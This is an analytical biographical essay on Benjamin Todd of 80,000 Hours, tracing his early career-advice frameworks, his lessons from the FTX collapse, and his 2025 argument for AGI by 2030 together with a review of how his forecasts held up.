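# Benjamin Todd's turn from effective altruism career advice to AGI

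## Todd's role at 80,000 Hours and its advice before 2022

Benjamin Todd is a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a London non-profit that gives free advice to people who want to do good through their careers. He ran it for ten years and through it helped build effective altruism, which is both a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good and the community around those ideas. In May 2022 he moved from chief executive to president. He now writes mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. 80,000 Hours also decided to concentrate on AGI in March 2025. Definitions of AGI vary, and forecasters who use stricter ones tend to predict that it will arrive later.

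Todd studied physics and philosophy at Oxford and, by his own account, was dissatisfied with the career advice he got there. While still a student, he met the philosopher William MacAskill. The two formed a discussion group and lectured on how to choose a career, then set up an organisation to spread their ideas, according to Y Combinator's *80,000 Hours (YC S15) Helps Top Graduates Choose Careers That Matter*. They founded it in July 2011 and called it High Impact Careers for about the first year, according to Effective Altruism Forum's *80,000 Hours*. The later name refers to the approximate number of hours in a working life, which EA Funds' *80,000 Hours* calculates as 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Todd explained in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *How to use your career to have a large impact* (2021), that he used the name because people who think about living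 ethically tend to think of recycling or fair trade, even though their working hours are by far the biggest thing they have to give.

### Choosing a cause

Todd's career advice started with the choice of a cause area, a problem that people can work on, such as global health, pandemics or risks from AI. Most career advice for idealists starts instead from what they already care about. In *A framework for strategically selecting a cause*, Todd (2013) defined a cause as a set of opportunities to make a difference where the people working on them tend to share knowledge, skills and core values. The approach was meant to be cause-impartial, meaning that people pick a problem by how much good they can expect to do, without a prior commitment to any particular problem.

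80,000 Hours compared problems on three criteria: scale (how many people a problem affects), neglectedness (how many people already work on it) and tractability, or solvability (how easy it is to make progress). Neglectedness matters because the first few people to work on a problem usually find easier gains than the thousandth. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* includes personal fit as a fourth criterion. By 2021 Todd had made the three criteria part of a wider scheme for judging careers. He told Clearer Thinking that impact depends on the problem, the solution, the leverage a job gives and the person's fit for it. He thought these factors multiply, so an option twice as good on each would be sixteen times better overall. He also thought the choice of problem usually mattered most, because people rarely compare problems at all.

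An early set of scores appeared in January 2014, in 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (2014). The top six causes out of eleven were these, with 5 meaning very high relative to the others:

| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation research (working out which causes do most good) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 |
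| Research policy and infrastructure | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 |

80,000 Hours listed AGI under catastrophic risks, as one of several future technologies that might be dangerous, and called this an unusual view that it took seriously. Low tractability reduced the category's score. Nobody knew which interventions would work, and research into the dangers of synthetic biology, for example, might help someone build a weapon. Global health was more tractable. Several randomised trials supported insecticide-treated bed nets, which cost several thousand dollars per life saved. The staff called the scores informed guesses and acknowledged that they might be biased, since they worked on the two top-scoring causes themselves.

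In the 2016 ranking, which Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* summarises, risks from AI came first of ten areas and health in the developing world came last. 80,000 Hours rated AI more than a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, which means a lead of over six points on a scale where two points stood for a factor of ten. The 2014 numbers had no such scale, so the two lists do not show how far opinion had moved. When 80,000 Hours (2025) announced its turn to AGI, it noted that AI risk had held first place since 2016. One reason it gave for the new strategy was a change in the expected date, as AGI by 2030 now looked plausible, "much sooner than most of us would have predicted 5 years ago".

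The thousandfold gap depended on the organisation's baseline assumptions, and readers could take a quiz to change those and get a different answer. The most influential assumption was longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Todd put it more strongly in a 2020 podcast, Koehler, Todd and colleagues' *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, saying roughly that what matters most about an action is its effects over thousands or even millions of years.

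Under the framework, a reader who doubts that anybody can influence events so far ahead, and wants proof that an intervention works before committing a career to it, would choose global health, where interventions have been tested in trials. A reader who accepts longtermism might well work on pandemic prevention if he trained as a biologist, or on AI safety if he is good at mathematics and programming. Todd told Koehler and colleagues that people who reject longtermism tend to choose global health or factory farming. He was unsure what he would do in their place, but said he might become a "medium-termist" who looks a few hundred years ahead, and work on climate change or still on pandemics.

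Personal fit could also change which path ranked highest for someone. In the same conversation, Todd worried that 80,000 Hours made its favoured paths too prominent, and that someone who would have been outstanding in psychology might instead scrape through an economics doctorate because the website recommended it.

### Building skills and earning to give

Todd's advice on skills focused on what he called career capital, meaning the skills, connections, reputation and credentials that put a person in a better position to do good later. He told Clearer Thinking that most people reach their peak productivity between about 40 and 60, so a young graduate should plan for the long term and pick work they can bear to stick with. The 2014 ranking came with similar advice to stay flexible, since the list of top causes would probably change.

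How long someone should keep investing in career capital depends on when they expect the most important moment to come. Todd told Koehler and colleagues that someone who expects it next year has no reason to start a PhD, while someone who expects it in a few decades probably does. People also had to choose between transferable capital, such as management skill, and specialist capital that is useful in only a few careers. Todd listed this trade-off among the things 80,000 Hours might be getting wrong, because the answer could change which careers looked best.

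In its early years 80,000 Hours strongly emphasised earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. From around 2015, according to the Effective Altruism Forum, it played this path down in favour of direct work, especially in research, advocacy and policy. Readers of the 2014 ranking had been told to weigh their money, skills, experience and comparative advantage. By that reasoning, earning to give suits someone who can earn far more than most people but has no special talent for the work their donations would fund. Earning to give also makes the choice of charity very important. Todd cited estimates by GiveWell, which researches charities, that malaria nets and deworming did 10 or 20 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to very poor people.

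### What Todd said about AI before 2022

In October 2017, Todd argued in *The case for reducing existential risk* (Todd, 2017) that humanity's first priority should be to survive. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically limit what humanity might achieve. Todd based his estimate of the risk from AI on a poll of 350 machine-learning researchers. According to the full article on the 80,000 Hours site, their median estimate was a 50% chance within 45 years, and a 75% chance by the end of the century, of a machine that can do all work tasks better than humans. This is a stricter test than most definitions of AGI. The researchers also gave a 5% chance that such a machine would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Todd multiplied 5% by 75% to get a chance of "about 4%" for a major AI disaster within the century.

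This is a rough calculation that combines the median answers to two separate questions, and Todd warned that the researchers' answers varied considerably with the wording. He also suspected that people who make their living from AI would lean towards optimism. The figure is not a personal forecast of when AGI would arrive. Taken at face value, the 45-year median points to about 2062. 80,000 Hours later added a much higher figure to the article, from the philosopher Toby Ord, one of its trustees. In 2020, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10.

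Part of the 2017 article's case for reducing extinction risk did not depend on longtermism. A 3% chance of extinction over the century, in a world of ten billion people, means 300 million expected deaths, which Todd thought was probably more than the diseases of poverty would cause in that time. This gives even readers who care only about people alive this century some reason to consider extinction risk. But the estimate measures the size of the problem, not how much one more worker could reduce it, and a sceptic could still prefer bed nets, where the cost of saving a life is fairly well known. In a January 2022 comment, Todd described the article as 80,000 Hours' main case for focusing more on existential risk during years when the effective altruism community shifted towards it. He thought the organisation had probably influenced that shift.

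He was much less sure whether the matter was urgent. In 80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism* (August 2020), he gave a sympathetic account of the view that it was not. Patient longtermists accept that the far future matters enormously but doubt that the present is an unusually important time to act. MacAskill had argued that we probably do not live at the most influential time in history. Philip Trammell, another Oxford researcher, had argued for investing money now so that later altruists have more to spend, and Ben Garfinkel had criticised the best-known argument that AI needs attention within a few decades. If they were right, the best options were researching priorities, building a lasting movement, saving money and gaining career capital. Todd noted that all three remained unsure, and that patient longtermists still wanted some work on AI safety.

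The following month, Todd told Koehler and colleagues that his own position was "a bit more focused on the urgent longtermism", with the patient kind second. He named AI safety as one of four main priorities, alongside biological risks, nuclear security and the extreme tail of climate change. He also explained how much the advice depended on timing. In Trammell's model, an altruist who thinks the next hundred years are unusually influential should spend a couple of percent of their resources a year, perhaps only one percentage point more than a patient altruist. One who thinks the next decade is unusually influential should spend something like 10% a year. The same reasoning applied to career capital. On Todd's reasoning in 2020, a belief that AGI was only a few years away would change the advice a great deal, but he did not yet hold that belief.

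Around the same time, he was giving more weight to "earning to save", a version of earning to give in which the earner invests the money and donates it later. In *An argument for keeping open the option of earning to save*, Todd (2020) wrote that he had once thought this was mainly of interest to the most patient longtermists but now saw a broader case for it.

By September 2021 his tone on AI had sharpened somewhat. He told Clearer Thinking that a change "as big as the industrial revolution" might come "in our lifetimes", and that AI progress had been faster than he and his colleagues expected. He gave no probabilities. In the same interview he resisted the idea that 80,000 Hours had moved away from global poverty. He said that catastrophic risks were already at the top of its first ranked list, in 2013, and that 80,000 Hours had covered a broader range of problems partly because it expected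 too few readers to be interested in the stranger ones. The January 2014 list only partly supports his claim about the ranking. It places catastrophic risks third, below two entries that are both ways of finding or supporting other causes.

Todd believed that AI was the top problem but did not work on it himself. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in May 2026, he said that the organisation had issued "a mini call to action" on AI in 2015 or 2016, when OpenAI had just started and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. He still thought that building effective altruism suited his skills better. He also thought that the evidence on AI was very uncertain, and that a community of people willing to switch causes could move to whatever turned out to matter most. "I almost wish I'd followed that advice more myself," he said. He was recalling this ten years later,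 but his account fits what he wrote at the time.

### From chief executive to president

In May 2022 80,000 Hours announced that Howie Lempel, its chief of staff, would become chief executive and Todd president. Todd wrote that after ten years he had "become less excited about overseeing several aspects of the organisation's on-going operation". He had asked the board to look into it, and they recommended Lempel. As president he would have no set duties but would advise on strategy and the website, write, and help with outreach. He also wanted to explore a growing list of other projects in effective altruism. He did not mention AI, and Lempel expected no major change of strategic direction. The announcement came about six months before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, so the collapse cannot explain why he stepped down.

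Lempel ran the organisation only briefly before Brenton Mayer became interim chief executive in late 2022. In its review of the period, 80,000 Hours (2025) described "a prolonged period of interim arrangements following the FTX collapse". Lempel later left for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The 80,000 Hours notice advertising the vacancy still listed him as CEO.

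Niel Bowerman took over as CEO in January 2024. In *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours*, Wiblin wrote that the selection committee, which included MacAskill, expected Bowerman to shift 80,000 Hours' strategy "to keep up with events in the world". Wiblin did not name AI as one of those events. The committee had asked Todd and Lempel for their views on the choice, but Wiblin did not report what Todd advised.

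Todd is still president of 80,000 Hours. According to his website, he writes a Substack newsletter about AI and how to respond to it, and consults on strategy for projects that aim to tackle AI's risks, including the research group Epoch AI and an AI-focused hedge fund. Penguin published his book of career advice, also called *80,000 Hours*, in May 2026.

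## What Todd concluded about effective altruism after FTX

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded and ran, collapsed in November 2022. It had fraudulently used billions of dollars of customers' money for risky bets and could not pay those who wanted to withdraw, according to Dellinger's *Sam Bankman-Fried Says AI Has 25% Chance of Ending Humanity* (2026). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he received a 25-year prison sentence in 2024. An appeals court upheld the judgment in June 2026, and his petition to the Supreme Court was still pending in October, according to YesPress' *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026).

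Bankman-Fried was also the most famous advocate of earning to give. MacAskill had introduced him to effective altruism, as MacAskill wrote in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), and later advised the FTX Future Fund, which gave Bankman-Fried's money to effective altruist causes. 80,000 Hours had interviewed Bankman-Fried on its podcast and presented him as frugal. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, later said he had simply believed press reports of this frugality. Todd came to think that linking 80,000 Hours with Bankman-Fried so publicly had been a mistake.

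Todd set out his conclusions in *My updates after FTX* (2023), which lists 22 changes of mind and then the views he had mostly kept. He wrote most of it in January 2023, before the trial, so he described the fraud as alleged. He spoke only for himself and warned that someone who started from different beliefs might reasonably move in the opposite direction.

### Trust and competence

Before FTX, Todd had acted as if effective altruists were more trustworthy than average. He still thought the typical one probably was, but he stopped relying on that. He worried about a minority who can do ambitious things but are reckless, deceptive or self-deluded. Because these people are hard to identify, he wanted checks on anyone in an influential position. He suggested acting as if more than 1% of the community were dangerous. At 1%, a random group of 100 members has about a 63% chance of including at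 least one dangerous person.

One commenter on *My updates after FTX*, a self-described "staunch utilitarian in principle", called this an overreaction. The commenter argued that trust comes in degrees and that the useful question is how much background checking the resources at stake warrant. The two positions are fairly close in practice, since Todd also wanted the most caution where the stakes were highest.

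Todd also lowered his opinion of the community's competence. He had taken financial success as a sign of ability, and he thought a halo effect and his desire for effective altruism to be "winning" had biased him. He adopted the working assumption that effective altruists judge character about as well as anyone else. He wrote that you should scrutinise people on your own side more if they seem to be doing unusually well. He also advised against deferring to people merely because they were effective altruists, especially on how to run an organisation or how likely fraud is.

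Some commenters thought Todd had left out the most awkward part, the warning signs from 2018. A group had quit Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and one commenter wrote that the group included some of 80,000 Hours' own staff, who had thought Bankman-Fried a bad actor. Todd replied that the 80,000 Hours team was still discussing this internally, and that he wished he had done more to investigate what happened at Alameda.

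### "Aggressive optimizing", governance and character

Todd mainly attributed what went wrong to a personality type he called "aggressive optimizing". People of this type are overconfident in a narrow view of their own and willing to act ambitiously on it, even when that breaks important norms. He thought this combined badly with any radical worldview, which could encourage the behaviour or help to rationalise it. His examples of such worldviews included some forms of effective altruism and longtermism, as well as radical socialism and deep ecology. He was not surprised that effective altruism attracted some extreme cases, because it is about optimising and rethinking ethics.

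He explained why this style is dangerous in *Some thoughts on moderation in doing good*, which 80,000 Hours published in May 2023. Everyone's model of the world leaves out things that matter. If people push hard for the one outcome that looks best in their model, they will probably sacrifice some of what it leaves out. The danger is greatest when the missing things are hard to measure, because people are tempted to accept a vague loss in exchange for a concrete gain.

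Todd proposed "cautious contrarianism", in which a person starts from conventional wisdom and makes only a couple of carefully considered bets against it, explaining for each what other people have missed. He did not think people should simply follow convention, which has a poor moral record of its own. They should first rule out anything that looks very bad from an important point of view, then look for the option with the most upside. A bet can be worth making even with an 80% chance of being wrong, as long as being wrong does little harm. He gave the example of the Shrimp Welfare Project, where the likely worst result is wasted money if shrimp turn out not to matter. Todd doubted that these rules were clear enough to prevent much dangerous behaviour, and thought the most important rule was not to harm others for the greater good.

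His more ordinary remedies included boards that actually evaluate the chief executive, with more junior members if senior people lack the time. He also suggested that charities might refuse money from organisations without proper governance. He favoured better protection for whistleblowers, though he doubted it would have exposed FTX.

Todd's advice about character was harder to apply. He wanted people to take small signs of dishonesty more seriously and to share such concerns, even if that meant more gossip, but he had also concluded that character was harder to judge than he had thought. One commenter objected that screening for integrity does nothing once a bad actor passes the screen, and preferred systems that assume anyone might act badly. The FTX case supports the commenter. MacAskill wrote that everyone he had heard from described Nishad Singh, one of the executives who pleaded guilty,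 as kind, thoughtful and honest. MacAskill thought it would have helped more to know that FTX had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. Todd partly accepted the commenter's point, since he advised against plans that depend on people being unusually virtuous.

### Why he kept the core ideas

Todd still believed that people should help others more, and do so more impartially and with better evidence. He also kept effective altruism's main practical positions, including work on existential risk, help for the developing world and donating 10% of income. He thought critics paid too much attention to Bankman-Fried's ideas because ideas are more interesting than ordinary human failings. He argued that one man's conduct is weak evidence about whether it makes sense to treat people more equally or whether GiveWell's research is correct. He thought longtermism played an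 even smaller part in what happened, because without it Bankman-Fried would have supported animal welfare instead.

He also disagreed that effective altruists' tolerance of risk had caused the disaster. Bankman-Fried had said he would keep accepting the gamble in the St Petersburg paradox, which in its simplest form means repeatedly staking everything at favourable odds. Someone who bets everything ten times, with a 51% chance of doubling it each time, raises their expected wealth by about 22%, but more than 99.8% of the time they end up with nothing. Todd knew nobody else in the community who would happily take such a gamble. He also thought the fraud was a bad bet even by the founders' own standards, because they were likely to be caught and the damage would be enormous.

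Many critics concluded more broadly that people who had missed a risk to themselves should not be believed about risks to humanity. Todd thought these were entirely different kinds of judgement. He wrote that you would not ignore a pandemic researcher's warnings just because the researcher had failed to notice that their partner was cheating on them.

The analogy works well for claims that outsiders can check, because the researcher's evidence about viruses and past outbreaks is just as good whatever is happening at home. But it is too favorable to effective altruists. Judging Bankman-Fried was part of their work, since they took his money, made plans that depended on it and promoted him. They also had warnings, though MacAskill recalled a widespread belief that the misgivings of 2018 had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had since matured. A closer comparison would be a researcher who dismissed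 colleagues' doubts about the laboratory's main funder. The data would be unaffected, but it would be reasonable to trust that researcher a little less on questions that depend on weighing conflicting opinions with little data, as predictions about AI and human extinction often do.

Todd stated the best opposing argument himself. Anyone who had thought effective altruists had unusually good judgement should have expected them to have a better than usual chance of spotting the fraud, yet they did no better than professional investors or the financial press. Perhaps such a person should now have less confidence in all of effective altruists' unusual positions, and the least in those furthest from conventional wisdom. Todd was unsure about the argument but did not give it much weight.

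How much weight missing the fraud deserves depends on how easy it was to spot. Suppose, for illustration, that a group with excellent judgement had a 30% chance of catching it and an ordinary group had 10%. Someone who initially gave a 50% chance that effective altruists were the better group should lower that only slightly, to about 44%. Todd noted that in early 2022 about 40 forecasters on the website Metaculus had given only a 1% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year. If the fraud was that hard to see, missing it is weak evidence about anyone's general judgement.

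The self-described utilitarian also objected that people concerned about AI risk assume intelligence generalises from one task to another, so it was odd for them to fail badly at one thing and not lower their estimate of their overall competence. This is clever but not very strong, because an AI might have general abilities even if a particular group of people do not. The commenter's better point was that speculative ideas in effective altruism often involve long chains of reasoning, which many people accept on trust from researchers who stand to gain money or status from interesting conclusions. If members are less reliable than they seemed, anyone who accepted the case for AI risk on trust should be less confident in it. Someone who has worked through the arguments has less reason to change their mind. Todd similarly advised people to judge the arguments on their merits.

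Todd fully accepted one version of the criticism, that effective altruists cannot manage existential risks on humanity's behalf. He thought the work needed major governments and orders of magnitude more people.

### The dispute over utilitarians

The sharpest argument in the comments was about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Todd had written that the community should be less welcoming to "proudly self-identified & gung-ho utilitarians", because they were more likely to be aggressive optimisers. A proud utilitarian replied that caring about everyone's wellbeing had not caused Bankman-Fried's behaviour, and that ambition and callousness were more likely causes. Todd basically agreed, and said he had tried to emphasise personality much more than ideology. But he still thought it plausible that confidence in maximising a single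 value could lead to dangerous behaviour.

Another commenter argued that every ideology tells people to maximise whatever it counts as good, citing Marxists and many religious believers. Todd replied that utilitarianism does so more explicitly and, at least on the surface, removes the usual safeguards, since virtues, laws and moral rules can all give way to the greater good. He said environmentalists do not normally hold that lying and cheating are acceptable in principle if they help the environment. A user called Cullen accepted that utilitarianism maximises more than most ideologies, but pointed out that people have also justified extreme measures by the need to minimise violations of rights.

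One commenter cited research that psychopaths are more likely to have utilitarian intuitions. If 2% of the population are psychopaths and they are twice as likely as other people to be utilitarians, then about 4% of utilitarians would be psychopaths. A user called Arepo objected that this does not show who joins utilitarian communities, since psychopaths might not want to or might not fit in. Arepo remained sceptical, but came to think there was some reason for concern.

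Todd narrowed his claim during the discussion. He said he was most worried about people who are highly confident in utilitarianism and have no qualms about acting on it, and he agreed that "naively optimizing" was usually a clearer description. Another commenter noted that someone can lie for the greater good while feeling very unsure and guilty about it, and Todd conceded that confidence might not be the key trait. He also said that the scandal had no bearing on whether utilitarianism is true. In the essay on moderation, he wrote that he did not identify as a utilitarian because ethics was too uncertain for him to identify with any single perspective.

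### The community and the brand

Todd's view of the community changed more than his view of its ideas. Growing the community was worth less if it contained more dangerous people, was less competent and was less able to run on trust than he had believed. He thought it plausible that at least half of the community-building work funded in 2022, meaning efforts to recruit people and bring them together, should not be funded in future. He was still keen on books and other ways of spreading the ideas.

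Todd also estimated that the capital available to effective altruist causes had fallen to about a third of its earlier level. He thought an extra donation had become about twice as valuable, rather than three times, because donors would give more in future. He admitted that he should have planned for a portfolio two or three times smaller than his earlier estimates, partly because he knew cryptocurrency was in a boom. Still, he did not see how effective altruism could stop relying on billionaires. One billionaire gives about as much as 5,000 Google engineers who each donate 30% of their income, and the whole community had fewer people than that.

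Todd became less keen on effective altruism as an identity. He argued that people whose friends, housing and income all depend on the community find it harder to criticise it and easier to trust someone just for being a member. He preferred to see effective altruism as a set of ideas that people use in an otherwise normal life. In the comments, he said that his own social life was almost entirely outside the community.

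Early evidence about the damage was mixed. Todd reported that 80,000 Hours' figures seemed unaffected. Pledges had fallen at Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate 10% of their income, but he at first attributed this largely to the lack of a December pledge drive. When a commenter questioned this explanation, he agreed that the numbers looked worse than he had expected. Another user later compiled data on a range of measures and found a clear and sizeable decline after FTX.

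Todd also thought that sharing the name "effective altruism" had greater downsides than before. Critics were blaming many people and organisations for FTX, and were digging up other problems. He expected journalists and public intellectuals to be sceptical for some time, and thought opinion might get worse as television programmes about FTX came out. He wrote that groups that wanted broad appeal should distance themselves from effective altruism and longtermism.

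One commenter thought this advice would make things worse, because the community would be torn apart if everyone doing good work distanced themselves from it. Todd agreed that distancing had significant costs, and said in the post that he hoped others would stay and improve the community. MacAskill called Todd's post good but did not agree with all of it. He too rejected the idea that effective altruists are exceptional, and thought he had been too trusting. But he put more emphasis than Todd on people being willing to defend effective altruism by name, because he feared that less work would get done on the world's most important problems if they left.

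Todd was right that the bad press would last. In November, Mental Floss' *What Is Effective Altruism?* (2026) reported that Netflix had released a series about Bankman-Fried called *The Altruists*. In December, Fortune published Scharpf's *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026). But the movement survived its bad reputation. In August 2026, Pearl's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* described a Financial Times article arguing that investments in AI had revived it. None of these articles measures public opinion, and in 2023 Todd believed that most people had never heard of effective altruism.

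### Towards writing about AI

In *My updates after FTX*, Todd said the downsides of sharing a brand made him more inclined to write about specific causes "like AI alignment rather than EA itself", or about broader subjects such as having a satisfying career. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also thought it more plausible that 80,000 Hours should build its own identity and send more people to communities focused on particular causes, while still introducing them to effective altruism.

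This is good evidence that FTX influenced his choice of subject, but he gave no new view in the post on when AGI would arrive. The turn towards AI is also slightly at odds with his new enthusiasm for moderation. In the May 2023 essay, he guessed that more moderate effective altruists tend to choose global health and less moderate ones AI alignment. But he thought people could work on alignment in a moderate way, because it matters more to be moderate in what you do than in what you believe.

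Todd's 2026 interviews fit the changes he described. On EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), he still recommended earning to give for people it suits, provided the career is at least morally neutral. His example was Fred Mulder, an art dealer who helped raise many millions for charity. In 2023 he had been sceptical of encouraging people to aim to become billionaires, but had seen little problem with, say, a software engineer who donates. He also told EconTalk that making the world better was one of several parts of his life. In *Benjamin Todd* (2026), the writer Jay Michaelson raised the complaint that effective altruists worry about distant dangers while people suffer from nearer ones. Todd answered that AI-related risks such as engineered bioweapons would probably come before the mass automation of work.

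After FTX, Todd also became more sceptical of plans that put people in influential positions, for example in politics or AI laboratories, so that they can make hard decisions at a crucial moment. Such plans depend on those people having good character, which he now thought was difficult to judge. He did not rule these plans out, and in 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he was still discussing the trade-offs of working at leading AI companies.

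## Todd's case for AGI by 2030 and how his forecasts fared

Todd had said after FTX that he wanted to write about particular causes such as AI, and by the end of 2024 he was doing so. Between December 2024 and July 2025 he published twelve posts on his Substack, all about AI. One of the first, dated 22 December 2024, was about how an ordinary person can prepare for AGI. He had been writing about AGI since 2014, when its arrival within five years had "seemed very unlikely" to him, but his estimate of when it might come had since changed.

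The timing suggests that technical progress changed that estimate, even if FTX influenced his choice of subject. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in the same month, and in February 2025 Todd called teaching AI to reason "this year's most important story". He set out the full argument that spring in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025). He used AGI in its usual broad sense there, but preferred to forecast the narrower category of AI that can contribute meaningfully to AI research, because such systems could speed up all later developments.

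### The four drivers

The first driver was larger base models. In pretraining, developers have a neural network predict missing text and adjust its parameters to improve its predictions, over trillions of pieces of data. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms let each unit of it do about three times as much every year. Together these gave twelvefold annual growth in what Todd called effective compute. Five years of growth at that rate after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 would be about 250,000-fold, close to his figure of 300,000-fold by 2028. That increase would match the one from GPT-2, which could just about string some paragraphs together, to GPT-4, which beat most high-school students at college entrance exams.

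The second driver was training models to reason. Developers give a model a problem with a checkable answer, ask it to write out its reasoning, and adjust it towards reasoning that led to a correct answer. Todd's main evidence was GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer and other people cannot, even with Google. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing. In late 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored 70%, about level with the PhDs. The method also produces training data, since developers can have a model attempt 100,000 maths problems and train the next model on the correct solutions. The method works best in maths, science and coding. Todd expected the skills to carry over at least a little to areas like business strategy, but how far they would do so was a crucial open question.

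The third driver was longer thinking time. Todd estimated that GPT-4o could usefully work on a problem for about a minute, and the later model o1 for the equivalent of an hour. Developers can then train a new model to immediately give the answers that an earlier model needed long reasoning to reach, then let the new model reason for longer too.

The fourth driver was software that turns models into agents by giving them a memory and tools such as a web browser. An agent makes a plan, acts, checks the results and revises the plan until it reaches the goal. Raising an agent's reliability from 90% to 99% per step raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from 12% to 82%. Todd thought agency was the most uncertain of the four drivers.

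He tracked their combined effect with the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluation group METR had found that the time horizon for software and computer tasks was a few seconds for GPT-2, a few minutes for GPT-4, and just under an hour for the newest models in early 2025. If the trend continued, AI would handle tasks that take a person several weeks by the end of 2028.

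### Why 2030

Todd expected the inputs to this progress to hit limits soon after 2028. A model that size might cost $10 billion to train. The next generation would need hundreds of billions, an investment on the scale of the Apollo programme, and the one after that would need trillions. AI chips were on course to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably make five times as many, but making fifty times as many would be a huge challenge.

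Todd also expected a shortage of researchers. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so a constant rate of progress needs a workforce that keeps doubling. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. Todd thought this kind of growth could last until the end of the decade but would probably slow in the early 2030s, unless AI could do the researchers' work by then.

He concluded that between about 2028 and 2032, AI might become useful enough to pay for its further training and help with the research, in which case progress would continue or accelerate. Otherwise, progress would slow during those years. He allowed for cases in between, such as a conflict over Taiwan that delayed AGI into the early 2030s.

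Todd may have overstated how sharp the slowdown would be. He wrote that if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by only 50% a year, another leap as large as GPT-4's over GPT-3 would take more than 14 years, compared with 2.5 at the recent pace. The 14-year figure is correct if 50% is the combined growth rate. If each grew by 50%, the leap would take seven or eight years, which would make AGI in the late 2030s much more plausible.

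The limits make AGI less likely in any given year after 2030 without making it more likely before then. To argue that AGI could arrive by then, Todd relied on the trends, and he was unsure how far they would go. He put the two scenarios at roughly 50:50, and said his estimate could vary between 30% and 80% depending on the day. He was firmer that anything below 10% was overconfident. In the recorded version of the article, he said, "I definitely don't think it's guaranteed to happen".

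### Experts and company leaders

Todd was not an expert and wanted to defer to people who were, but each group he found had its own weaknesses. In *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (2025), he reviewed their forecasts as of early 2025. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median 25% chance of AGI by the early 2030s and 50% by 2047, but their dates for the automation of particular tasks and jobs were inconsistent. Forecasters on Metaculus gave 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2031, using a definition that mixed robotics with mental work. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, gave only 25% by 2047. A group of superforecasters called Samotsvety gave about 28% by 2030, though people who choose to focus on AI may be the ones who already expect AGI soon. Todd concluded that AGI before 2030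 was within the range of expert opinion.

Todd opened *The case for AGI by 2030* by noting that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all become more confident that AGI was close. Several readers thought this was a bad place to start, because company heads need to impress investors. One pointed out that Elon Musk had promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year since 2015. Another thought it inconsistent to quote chief executives while dismissing AI researchers for not being expert forecasters. Todd answered that he would neither defer to the leaders nor ignore them, and that his argument did not depend on them. He was right that it did not depend on them, since the growth of computing power and the benchmark results would be the same without the quotations, but the charge of inconsistency was fair.

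### How the forecasts fared

In October 2026, Todd checked 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). All four drivers had kept working. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He wrote that you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

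Todd made his formal predictions for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he joined in August 2025, and admitted that he had rushed them. He predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems with checkable answers. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were too low, though higher than those of most other panellists.

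His informal guess about FrontierMath was better than his later formal forecast. In the spring 2025 article, he extrapolated the trend to between 50% and a near-perfect score by the end of 2026. A few months later, he made a formal forecast well below that range.

His worst miss was on unsolved mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Formally validating the solution could take several years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of a result like this by December 2027. It came more than a year before that deadline and with so many others that bad luck is a poor explanation for his miss. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Most experts did no better. In a December 2024 survey of more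 than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for such a result was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert estimate on Todd's own panel was 60% by 2040.

He did better on METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models got there in April. Todd had predicted six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and in October this seemed on track. But METR's time horizon estimates have become hard to interpret. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that when METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks half the time, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year and felt within two months that this was much too low.

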